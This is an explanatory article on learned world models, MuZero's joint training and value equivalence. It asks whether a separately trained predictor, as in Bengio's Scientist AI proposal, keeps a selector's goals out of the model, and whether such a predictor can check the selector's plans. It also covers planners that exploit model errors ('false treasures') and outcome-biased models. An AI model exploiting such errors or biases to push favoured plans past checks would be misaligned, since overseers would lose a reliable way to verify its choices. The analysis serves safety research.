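# Predictive World Models and Value-Equivalent Models like MuZero: Does Separate Training Keep the Selector's Goals Out?

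## What are a world model and a selector, and what is in dispute?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A selector is the component that consults the model and picks an action or, in science, an experiment. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), credits an early version of this pairing to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added to a controller a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations generated by such a model. The term "world model" has since spread to video generators and general-purpose simulators. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the term often has the narrower meaning of a function that predicts the next situation, together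 with one that predicts the reward.

The selector has an objective, but the model doesn't need one. Developers can train the model on whatever helps the selector do well, or train it only to be accurate and let the selector consult it from outside. The second approach appeals to researchers who want a system that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. Whether it gives them one depends partly on whether the selector's objective stays out of the model.

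### The vocabulary, on a drive home

Take a navigation app that guides a driver home. The state is the situation at a given moment: the car is at a junction at 5.40 on a weekday. The actions are the turns available there, one towards a drawbridge and one onto the ring road. The reward is a number that arrives after each step, here minus one for every minute on the road, so quick trips score highest. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action; "always take the bridge" is a policy. Value is the expected sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard way, which comes to

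v_π(s) = E_π[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | s ]

where π is the policy, s the state and r the reward at each step. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. On a short drive it can sit so close to 1 that it hardly matters.

Suppose the ring road always takes 18 minutes, while the bridge route takes 10 minutes, or 30 if the bridge lifts for a boat. The world model predicts a 30% chance of a lift, so the bridge route takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes on average. This gives it a value of −16 against −18 for the ring road, and the selector picks the bridge. The 30% prediction alone doesn't determine this choice, which also depends on the preference for short trips introduced in the comparison.

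A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output was, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the loss smaller. With the common log loss, a 30% forecast that the bridge will lift gives a loss of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the bridge stays down, and −ln 0.3, about 1.20, if it lifts. Training is accuracy-only when the loss measures only how well the model predicts observations, with no term for reward or for the usefulness of plans.

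The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and training uses it to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the calculations that led to the loss, so a loss on the selector's final choice can also change the model that the selector used.

A stop-gradient prevents this. It allows a loss to use a quantity but blocks that loss from changing the weights that produced it. If developers put one on the 30% forecast, the selector can learn from the forecast without changing the forecasting weights.

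A posterior is the set of probabilities produced by using Bayes' rule to update a prior, the probabilities held beforehand, on a dataset. Each theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that theory. Suppose the app starts with two equally likely theories, that the bridge lifts on half of all evenings and that it lifts on one in ten. Averaging them gives the 30% forecast. The bridge then lifts two evenings in a row, which has a probability of 0.25 under the first theory and 0.01 under the second, so the first theory's posterior probability is 0.25 / 0.26, or 96%. The forecast for the next evening rises to about 48%, the bridge route now takes nearly 20 minutes on average, and the selector switches to the ring road. The selector's objective stayed the same, and the update used only the prior and what happened on the two evenings.

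### Two ways to build the pair

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known case of joint training. Its selector is a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves inside the model before choosing a move to play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns the observation into an internal state, rolls that state forward through imagined actions, and at every step predicts the reward, the value and the policy that the search would recommend. A single loss trains all the parts together on those predictions. It does not require the internal state to hold enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

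They join the parts so that planning can improve the representation and model it depends on. This cannot happen if developers learn a representation, then a model, and only then plan with it, and modelling errors can compound as the planner looks further ahead. Grimm and colleagues also argue that a network unable to represent everything should represent what planning will use. They call two models value equivalent when both give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model can be value equivalent to the real environment and get everything else about it wrong. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), classical model learning ignores how the model will be used, so it may model irrelevant detail.

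The classical approach is the separated one, and Grimm and colleagues describe it as the common practice in model-based reinforcement learning. Its usual loss for predicting what happens next is

E_{(s,a)∼D} [ D_KL( p(·|s,a) ‖ p̃(·|s,a) ) ]

Here p is the true distribution over next states after action a in state s, p̃ is the model's estimate of it, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p̃ departs from p. The formula contains no reward or value, but it does depend on D, the distribution of states and actions over which the errors are averaged, and someone or something has to decide what D contains.

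Scientist AI is a proposal to build a very capable system on the separated plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to AI agents, "designed for understanding rather than pursuing goals". The system's central component takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this component the Predictor and formally defines its training target as the posterior given a fixed dataset. The paper also requires consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may favour a predictor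 because of the effects of deploying its answers.

(The 2025 paper reserves "world model" for the part that generates theories, and has a second network, the inference machine, answer questions from them. The two together do the job that the bridge forecast does for the app.)

A separate layer, which Bengio and his co-authors call the scaffold, does the choosing. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch, and a deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds before allowing the deployment.

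### Where the dispute arises

Bengio and his co-authors call their predictor non-agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines an agent as something with intelligence, affordances (scope to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but on this account a classifier that developers train on log loss has no such preference.

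Science requires more than forecasts, however. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, argues that without causal assumptions or actions, no amount of data can identify the right causal model, since a correlation may reflect causation in either direction, a common cause or a selection effect. One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, starting with the fact that causes generally precede effects. The critique seems right about a system that only observes, but the published design includes experiments. A separate generator is more likely to sample an experiment the more information it should yield about competing theories. Humans then carry out or simulate the sampled experiments, and the results are added to the dataset.

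That answers much of the objection, but the system now has the parts of a model-based agent: a model that predicts outcomes, a selector with an objective (information gain) and a loop that returns the results of the selector's choices as data. Training the model separately from the selector does not make it a different kind of system, because ordinary model-based agents are often trained that way too.

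Under a LessWrong post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, readers argued about whether the proposed system would be an agent. One held that it is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another answered that training determines whether it is one, and that nobody was proposing to train the model on the outcomes of the experiments it suggests. A third wondered whether a model and a way of using it might together make an agent when neither is one alone. Raymond D, another forum user, challenged the classifier example, arguing that anyone could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and that labeling its outputs "moves" would be enough to turn it into a chess agent. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues grant part of this. They write that a scaffold may also call on an untrusted agentic model, and that the whole system may then be agentic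 even if the Predictor is not.

Part of the dispute is over the word "agent". A narrower question, whether the selector's objective changes the model itself, is easier to test. If it does not, engineers can replace the selector and keep the model, and they can use the model to check what the selector proposes. If it does, that check is weakest on the plans the selector favours, which are the ones engineers most need to check. The objective can affect the model in at least three ways: gradients can carry it back into the weights, the selector can choose the training data, and developers can keep whichever trained version gives the selector the best results.

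### Agent-like shaping

Agent-like shaping is any of three effects that the selector's objective can have on the model: task-selected content, outcome bias and built-in choice.

Task-selected content means that the model represents what matters to the reward and leaves out the rest. MuZero's internal state can do this because training doesn't require it to preserve the screen. A navigation app built the same way might have a good estimate of the minutes each turn adds but no representation of boats or the river. Its predictions could all be correct, but it couldn't answer questions about boats.

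Outcome bias means that the model's errors lean systematically towards outcomes the objective favours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this with a classifier that gives one class twice the weight of another, and so has a preference that an evenly weighted classifier lacks. Suppose the loss gives double weight to evenings when the bridge stays down. If the bridge really stays down 70% of the time, the forecast that minimises this loss is (2 × 0.7) / (2 × 0.7 + 0.3), or about 82%. The bridge route then seems to take 13.5 minutes on average, when the true average is 16. After the two lifts in a row, the weighted estimate is about 16.4 minutes when the unbiased one is nearly 20, so the app keeps sending the driver to the bridge.

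An overly optimistic plan is not enough to show outcome bias, though. The same paper warns that a planner working with an overconfident model can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. Even a model whose errors scatter evenly in both directions will produce some, because the selector picks the highest-scoring of many options, which is often one the model has overrated. In that case, the selection causes the optimism. Distinguishing this from outcome bias requires checking the model's errors on cases the selector did not choose.

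Built-in choice means that the trained network ranks some actions above others even when the selector is removed. MuZero still played Atari games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy output alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

A model can show one of these effects without the others. The double-weighted bridge forecaster has outcome bias, but it need not have dropped any information about the river, and it doesn't recommend a road. Value prediction networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues name as perhaps MuZero's closest precursor, are trained so that their predicted rewards match those of the real environment. This leaves them as free as MuZero to drop whatever has no bearing on reward, but they have no policy output. A simple lookahead search chooses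 the actions, and without it the networks only produce scores. Raymond D's move classifier is close to being a player, since it scores moves directly and would need only one more line of code, "play the top-rated move", to choose them.

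## What does MuZero train its model to do?

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that preceded MuZero, picked its moves by searching ahead in a simulator that contained the rules of Go, chess or shogi. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the rules produced the next position in that search, gave the legal moves and ended a line of play when the game was over. MuZero keeps the search but replaces the rules with a learned model. Apart from a penalty on large weights, its training loss measures only the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy.

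### Three functions in one network

The representation function h turns observations into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). For Go it receives the last eight board positions, and for Atari the last 32 screens together with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next internal state:

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

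The superscript is the number of imagined steps, so s³ is the state after three imagined actions. The prediction function f computes a policy and a value from any internal state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) counts h and g as the world model. The function f is harder to classify because its policy output guides the search, which is some of the selector's work, but f is part of the same network as the model and trains with it.

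In the 2019 design, g is deterministic, so it returns exactly one next state for each state and action. For the drive home, it would not predict separate futures for a raised and a lowered bridge. Trained with a squared-error loss, it would predict a reward near −16 for the bridge route, the weighted average over the 10-minute and 30-minute trips. The search would still pick the right road, but the network need not represent the 30% chance of a lift anywhere.

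### How the search picks a move

The selector is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. The root is s⁰ and each branch is an action. Every branch stores a visit count N, an average value Q and a prior P, which is the probability that f gave to that action. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and keeps taking the action with the highest score:

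Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · [√(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))] · [c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here c₁ is 1.25 and c₂ is 19,652. The logarithm hardly matters at these search sizes, adding about 0.04 after 800 visits. Q is high for actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus proportional to the prior, which shrinks as the search revisits the action. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the tree.

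Suppose the app has run nine simulations at the junction. Seven took the bridge, which has a Q of 0.7 and a prior of 0.6, and two took the ring road, which has a Q of 0.55 and a prior of 0.4. The bridge scores 0.7 + 0.6 × 3/8 × 1.25 = 0.98. The ring road scores 0.55 + 0.4 × 3/3 × 1.25 = 1.05, so the tenth simulation goes there even though its Q and prior are lower. If its Q stays at 0.55, its score then drops to 0.95 and the eleventh simulation returns to the bridge.

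When a simulation reaches an action that no earlier one has tried, g computes the reward and the next state, f computes a policy and a value for that state, and the state joins the tree. The search then works back up the path, adding the predicted rewards to the discounted value from f, averaging the total into each branch's Q and raising each N by one. MuZero uses the value from f instead of estimating it by playing random moves from the new state, as older tree searches did.

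The rules of the game constrain MuZero's search only at the root, where it excludes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, the search could try an illegal move or play on after checkmate. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this works because the network soon stops predicting moves that never occur in its training games, and because they train it to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

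### Visit counts become the move and the target

Suppose the search at the junction finishes with 40 visits to the bridge and 10 to the ring road. MuZero samples its real action from these counts, raised to a power that depends on a temperature T:

probability of a = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the app takes the bridge 80% of the time, at T = 0.5 about 94%, and at T = 0.25 more than 99%. For Atari, the developers lowered T from 1 to 0.5 halfway through training, then to 0.25 for the last quarter, so play became less exploratory as the network improved.

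The same counts are also a training target. The search policy π gives the bridge 0.8 and the ring road 0.2, while f had predicted 0.6 and 0.4. The policy loss, −Σ π log p, is 0.59 and would reach its minimum of 0.50 if f matched the search. After training on this target, the next search from a similar junction starts with a stronger prior for the bridge.

A reader asked in the comments on Julian Schrittwieser's *MuZero Intuition* (2020) whether both sides of this loss come from the network rather than the environment. Schrittwieser, MuZero's lead author, agreed that the loss "involves the network on both sides", and explained that the search produces a better policy than f alone because it combines many value estimates. The policy target can therefore only be as good as those estimates. If the network overrates some kinds of position, the search will favour moves that lead to them, and the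 loss will train f to give those moves higher probability. Any correction has to come from the real rewards in the other two targets.

Built-in choice is no accident of training in MuZero, because one term of the loss directly rewards f for reproducing what the selector chose.

### The loss

To train the network, MuZero takes a stored position at time t and feeds h the observations up to that point. It then rolls the internal state forward with g for K steps, using the actions that it really played. Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5. The loss is

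l_t(θ) = Σ_{k=0…K} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights of h, g and f, and the last term is the penalty on large weights. The reward target u is whatever the real game paid out. The value target z depends on the game. In board games it is the final result, −1, 0 or +1, and the reward term drops out because nothing happens before the end. In Atari it is an n-step return, which adds up n real rewards and then lets the search estimate the rest:

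z_t = u_{t+1} + γ u_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) u_{t+n} + γ^n ν_{t+n}

Here ν is the value that the search returned at the later position, n is 10 and γ is 0.997. In the drive-home example, n is 2 and γ is 1. If the first two legs actually took 4 and 5 minutes and the search then estimated 7 minutes for the remaining drive, the target for the starting point is −4 − 5 − 7 = −16.

| Prediction | Target | Where the target comes from | Weights the gradient reaches |
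|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r^k, from g | u | The real game | g and h |
| Value v^k, from f | z | The final result, or n real rewards plus a search value | f and h, and also g when k ≥ 1 |
| Policy p^k, from f | π | Visit counts from the search | f and h, and also g when k ≥ 1 |

The gradient from an error in the policy predicted three steps ahead starts at p³, passes through f to the internal state s³, then goes back through g three times to h, which encoded the screen at time t. No stop-gradient interrupts that path, so a move that the search favoured three steps later changes how the network encodes the present screen. The developers only reduce this effect, by dividing each loss by K and halving the gradient at the start of the dynamics function, so that the total gradient stays about the same size however far the model unrolls.

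The visit counts and search values that MuZero uses as targets are stored with the game as fixed numbers before training uses them, so training never differentiates through the search. The selector's objective reaches the model as labels, and training adjusts the weights of all three functions to fit them.

The MuZero loss has no term that compares a predicted state with an observed one. Such a term could penalise any difference between s³ and the result of running h on the real screen at t+3. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) state in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dynamics learn only from predicting future rewards, values and policies. The screen at t+3 still influences training indirectly, because the search that produced π_{t+3} started from it. The state s³ must carry enough information to reproduce the outcome of that search, but it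 may lose everything else about the screen. The theory of value equivalence defines precisely how much can be lost.

### Where the training data comes from

One group of machines plays games with a recent copy of the network and saves the games and search results in a replay buffer. Another group trains the network on positions drawn from the buffer and sends the first group an updated copy every 1,000 training steps. The buffer holds the latest million games for Go, chess or shogi, and 125,000 stretches of 200 moves for Atari. For each board game, the developers used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for playing and only 16 for training.

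In Atari, MuZero samples a position more often the further its search value was from the return that followed, and scales down the loss on such positions to correct for the oversampling. All the positions come from games that MuZero played, so the selector determines which parts of the game the model is trained on.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze gets more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. The stored observations, actions and rewards stay the same, but the new searches update the visit counts and values used as training labels. These labels therefore reflect what the current selector would do. In the 2019 experiments, the new searches supplied the policy target for 80% of updates, and the variant drew about 2 samples from each state, up from 0.1 in the standard version.

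Hamrick and colleagues tested separately how much search helps MuZero by supplying policy targets and by choosing training actions. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, a box-pushing puzzle and Go on a small board, and a scale on which 0% is a randomly initialised policy and 100% is full MuZero. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to compute policy targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose training actions raised it to 66.7%. The similar gains suggest that a developer who removed the selector only from the loss would leave much of its influence in place.

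### Why the authors gave up predicting observations

Schrittwieser and colleagues also argued that planning pixel by pixel is computationally intractable in large problems. Some earlier systems avoided this by planning over compact internal states, but still trained those states to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that this used most of the model's capacity on detail that might not matter. In *MuZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) offer the analogy that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

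MuZero's h receives 32 Atari frames at a time, each with 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers. It compresses them into an internal state of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. Game screens are repetitive, so this compression needn't lose anything important, but the training loss does nothing to prevent it from doing so.

The 2019 MuZero paper's remaining argument was that no agent that learned a model of its observations had come close to the best Atari results. Those came from model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly without predicting what the environment will do. This argument was weaker than it looked. MuZero beat the best earlier model-based agent, SimPLe, on all 36 games with available scores, but SimPLe had learned from about two hours of play per game and MuZero from 20 billion frames. The paper also didn't test MuZero with an added observation loss. Hamrick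 and colleagues did, and found that it made the model slightly more accurate but left the agent's behaviour much the same.

Later work further undermined the idea that training a model to reconstruct its observations must waste the model's capacity. The Dreamer agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) trains its internal states to reconstruct the screen as well as to predict rewards. On the 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames each, it outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different gradients from shaping the representation, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction and less on rewards and values. Like MuZero, Dreamer rolls compact states forward, so its results don't answer the objection to planning in pixels.

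Google Research's *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, which introduced an earlier version of Dreamer, objected that methods like MuZero are specific to individual tasks, and that it was unclear how well they would generalise to new tasks or learn from data without rewards. MuZero's loss supports this objection, because every target in the table depends on the reward, including the visit counts and search values.

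### Results from 2019 and 2020

In chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules. In Go it played slightly better than AlphaZero, with a smaller network at each step of the search (16 residual blocks instead of 20).

The learned model also remained useful in much longer searches than those used in training. In the 2020 post, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that a trained MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points in Go as its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead should score about 99.7%. AlphaZero, searching with a perfect simulator, improved along almost the same curve. In Atari, extra search helped much less and the gains ended at around 100 simulations, which the researchers attribute to a less accurate model.

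Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Across 57 games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for the previous best agent, R2D2, which is model-free. MuZero outscored R2D2 on 42 of the games. When limited to 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze had a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free competitor.

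Despite these averages, MuZero failed completely in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 points, against 4,753 for a human tester, and in Venture it scored 0.4 against 1,188. If an agent never scores, its model's reward targets are all zero, and a network can fit those without representing anything about the game. An observation loss would still have given the network something to learn.

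### MuZero's descendants in 2025 and 2026

The clearest practical use is video compression. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) describes a version that decides how heavily to compress each frame of a YouTube video. After its launch on part of the site's live traffic, it cut the data rate by an average of 4% across a large and varied set of videos. Its developers turned complicated requirements on quality and data rate into a single win-or-loss signal by comparing each attempt with the agent's past performance. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* still describes MuZero as helping to compress YouTube videos.

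Elsewhere MuZero is mainly a research method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it a chapter and covers variants including EfficientZero, which is built to learn from little data, and Stochastic MuZero, which allows an action to have more than one possible outcome. Newer systems mostly keep the search and change the network. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses the same selection rule, with the same constants, in an agent that learns many tasks at once. *TransZero* (2025) uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, so that the search can expand many branches in parallel. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies when MuZero-style learning provably works in the simple setting of linear systems with random noise.

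Some recent designs add a loss term for next-state prediction, which the original MuZero lacks. The agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) splits its internal state into separate object slots, and its loss adds next-state prediction to the usual reward, value and policy terms. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) call their model value-equivalent but also train its predicted states to match the encoding of the agent's next observation.

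## What does a value-equivalent model know, and what does it leave out?

MuZero's loss allows the internal state to lose anything that has no bearing on reward, value or the search's choice of move. Value equivalence gives "no bearing" an exact meaning. Grimm and colleagues define it with the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of value by looking one step ahead:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

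The action a comes from the policy π, s′ is the state that follows, and v is any function that gives each state a number. The operator adds the reward for the step to the discounted v of the next state, and averages over everything that could happen. A learned model has its own version, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

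T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The condition compares only averages, and very different predictions can have the same average.

### One action, three outcomes

Suppose a planner values three possible next states at 3, 1 and 2, and an action leads to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the action's value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A model that always predicts the third state also gives 2, so it is value equivalent for these values even though the action never leads to that state.

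Any model with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ gives the right answer when 3p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ = 2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this reduces to p₁ = p₂, so a model that spreads probability evenly over the three outcomes also gives the right answer.

When the values change to 0, 5 and 0, perhaps because the planner has a new goal, the action is worth 2.5, but the model that always predicts the third outcome gives it a value of 0. If another action offered a guaranteed value of 1, the planner would take it and get 1.5 less on average than from the first action.

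| Model | Probabilities | Value if the outcomes are worth 3, 1, 2 | Value if they are worth 0, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always the third outcome | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Even spread | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2 | 1.67 |

Only one model matches both columns. The two value functions and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 give three equations in three unknowns. The new values require 5p₂ = 2.5, so p₂ is 0.5. The old values require p₁ = p₂, so p₁ is also 0.5 and p₃ is 0.

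The second function has to be independent of the first. Values of 7, 3 and 5 would add nothing, because they are the original values doubled plus 1, so any model that got the original average right would also get this one right.

### Why the class of acceptable models shrinks

Each pairing of a policy with a function adds equations that the model must satisfy. Adding policies or functions can therefore rule out models but never readmit them, and the true model always satisfies every equation. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model is left, or none if the network cannot represent a perfect one. Far smaller sets have the same effect. For policies, it is enough to include one for each action that always takes that action. For functions, a model that satisfies the equations for a given set also satisfies them for every weighted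 sum of its members.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) take an agent that has learned values for several goals but has no explicit model, and solve for the transition probabilities that would make those values consistent. In a finite deterministic environment, one typical goal is enough, because each action leads to a single next state and such a goal gives every state a different value. For example, if the possible outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 2, an action worth 3 must lead to the first. In a random environment, the goals have to span the whole set of states.

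They tested this in Four Rooms, a small grid maze. Near-perfect recovery took 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a model recovered from four goals that concerned only position was good enough to train new policies that reached target velocities almost optimally. So training on values can produce a broad model. How broad depends on how many different values the agent has to get right, and the recovery also relies on those values being accurate.

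### The case for getting the probabilities wrong

A network with limited capacity can't always both forecast accurately and value actions correctly. Suppose a network is so small that it must put 98% on one of the three outcomes and 1% on each of the others. Training only for accuracy would put the 98% on the first or second outcome, for an average log loss of 2.31, compared with 4.61 for the third. The planner would then value the action at 2.97 or 1.03. Putting the 98% on the third outcome is a much worse forecast, but it gives the correct value of exactly 2.

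Grimm and colleagues prove that the most accurate model a network can represent may not be value equivalent, even when the same network could represent one that is. They also compared training for accuracy with training for value equivalence on a ball-catching game, a pole-balancing task and Four Rooms. In each case they collected data with a random policy, learned a model of restricted size, planned with it and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the real environment. The value-equivalent models outperformed the accuracy-trained ones, especially when the models were smallest. This is good evidence for value equivalence when the goal is known in advance, but the experiments did not test the models on a new goal.

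### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition lets V contain any function at all, including ones that no policy could ever produce. *Proper Value Equivalence* removes that excess. Applying the Bellman operator k times looks k steps ahead, and as k grows the starting function matters less and less, until only the value of the policy remains. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if

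ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value of π inside the model and v_π its value in the real environment.

This class usually contains many models, even when Π includes every policy. If the state has two parts and the value depends on only one, a model can give the other any behaviour. Grimm and his co-authors show a model of Four Rooms in which the agent makes diagonal moves that the real maze forbids, but the errors balance out so that every policy still has the right value.

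The best policy in any such model is also the best policy in the real environment. This is guaranteed if Π contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, since the missing policy might be the only optimal one.

All of this holds only for one reward function. Suppose the three outcomes each end the game, with rewards of 3, 1 and 2. These rewards are the outcomes' values under every policy, and the model that always predicts the third outcome is properly value equivalent. A planner could use it indefinitely without making a mistake. The model's error matters only when the rewards change, for example to 0, 5 and 0. Content selected for a task does not harm the selector on that task, so good performance there cannot reveal it.

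### What a low MuZero loss guarantees

*Proper Value Equivalence* also contains the main theoretical link to MuZero. The proof uses a simplified loss, with no policy term and with squared errors on rewards and values, and it treats the values from the search as equal to the network's own. The result is

C · E[loss] ≥ (proper value-equivalence error for π)²

where π is the policy that played the training games and C is a positive constant.

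The proof uses the fact that a squared error averaged over samples is at least as large as the squared error of the averages. A small loss therefore means that the model's average predictions are close to the real averages, and that the value estimate v is close to its own n-step update. Each n-step update multiplies the error in v by at most γⁿ, so v is also close to the true value of π. The distance is at most the gap between v and its update, multiplied by 1/(1 − γⁿ).

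With MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, n = 10, K = 5), that multiplier is about 34. The proof also assumes that the largest error in v is less than g times the typical error, where g is at least 1. Even at g = 1, C is about 4,800, so a loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared error is below 48. The theorem therefore shows which way the loss pushes the model, but very little about how small the error gets.

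The theorem also covers only one policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and his co-authors tried to narrow the gap by storing MuZero's past policies with their value functions and training the model to be accurate for those policies too. This slightly but significantly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

### A loss that prefers the wrong model

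The first step of that proof is an inequality, and the difference between its two sides includes a variance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this variance can lead training to the wrong model. The result applies to stochastic models, which sample the next state from a probability distribution instead of computing a single next state.

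In the three-outcome example, training draws one outcome from the model and one from the real environment, and squares the difference between their values. With the original values, the true model's outcome matches the real one half the time and its value is off by 2 the other half, so its average loss is 2. The model that always predicts the third outcome is always off by 1, so its loss is 1. Training therefore favors this model over the true one, even though the third outcome never happens.

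Adding the second value function doesn't help. With values of 0, 5 and 0, both models have a loss of 12.5, so the total is 14.5 for the true model and 13.5 for the wrong one, which is the lowest possible total for any set of probabilities. The two value functions determine the probabilities exactly in theory, but minimizing the loss that people use in practice doesn't recover them.

Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, meaning the model with the lowest loss can be wrong even when a correct model is available. This happens because the loss penalises the variance of the model's own predictions along with its errors. They correct for this by estimating the variance from several model samples and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the correction lowers the true model's total to 7.25 and leaves the wrong model's at 13.5.

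The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic and so has no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can give the correct average value one step ahead even in a random environment. The model moves to a single state whose value equals that average, like the third outcome here.

With a stochastic model, the MuZero loss also damages the value estimates, because it compares the value of an imagined outcome with a target from a separately sampled real one. If an action were equally likely to lead to a state worth 3 or a state worth 1, both states would get targets that average 2, and their estimates would move toward 2 even if the model were perfect. Voelcker and colleagues found no easy correction for this and recommend learning values with a standard loss.

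In experiments on small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance in simulated control of a humanoid body, but made less difference in simulated control of a dog.

### Trained agents away from their own habits

The theory describes models that satisfy the equations exactly. He et al. measured how close real MuZero agents come to this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

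The agents' models evaluated the agents' own policies with close to zero error over short horizons. The error grew steadily up to the number of steps covered by the training loss, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that generated their data.

He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that the agent learned later, so searching with an early model was unlikely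 to discover them.

In their most telling test, Jinke He and colleagues removed most of the selector's guidance from the search. They replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model and gave every action equal weight instead of using the policy prior. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though far less well than the same search using the environment's real rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

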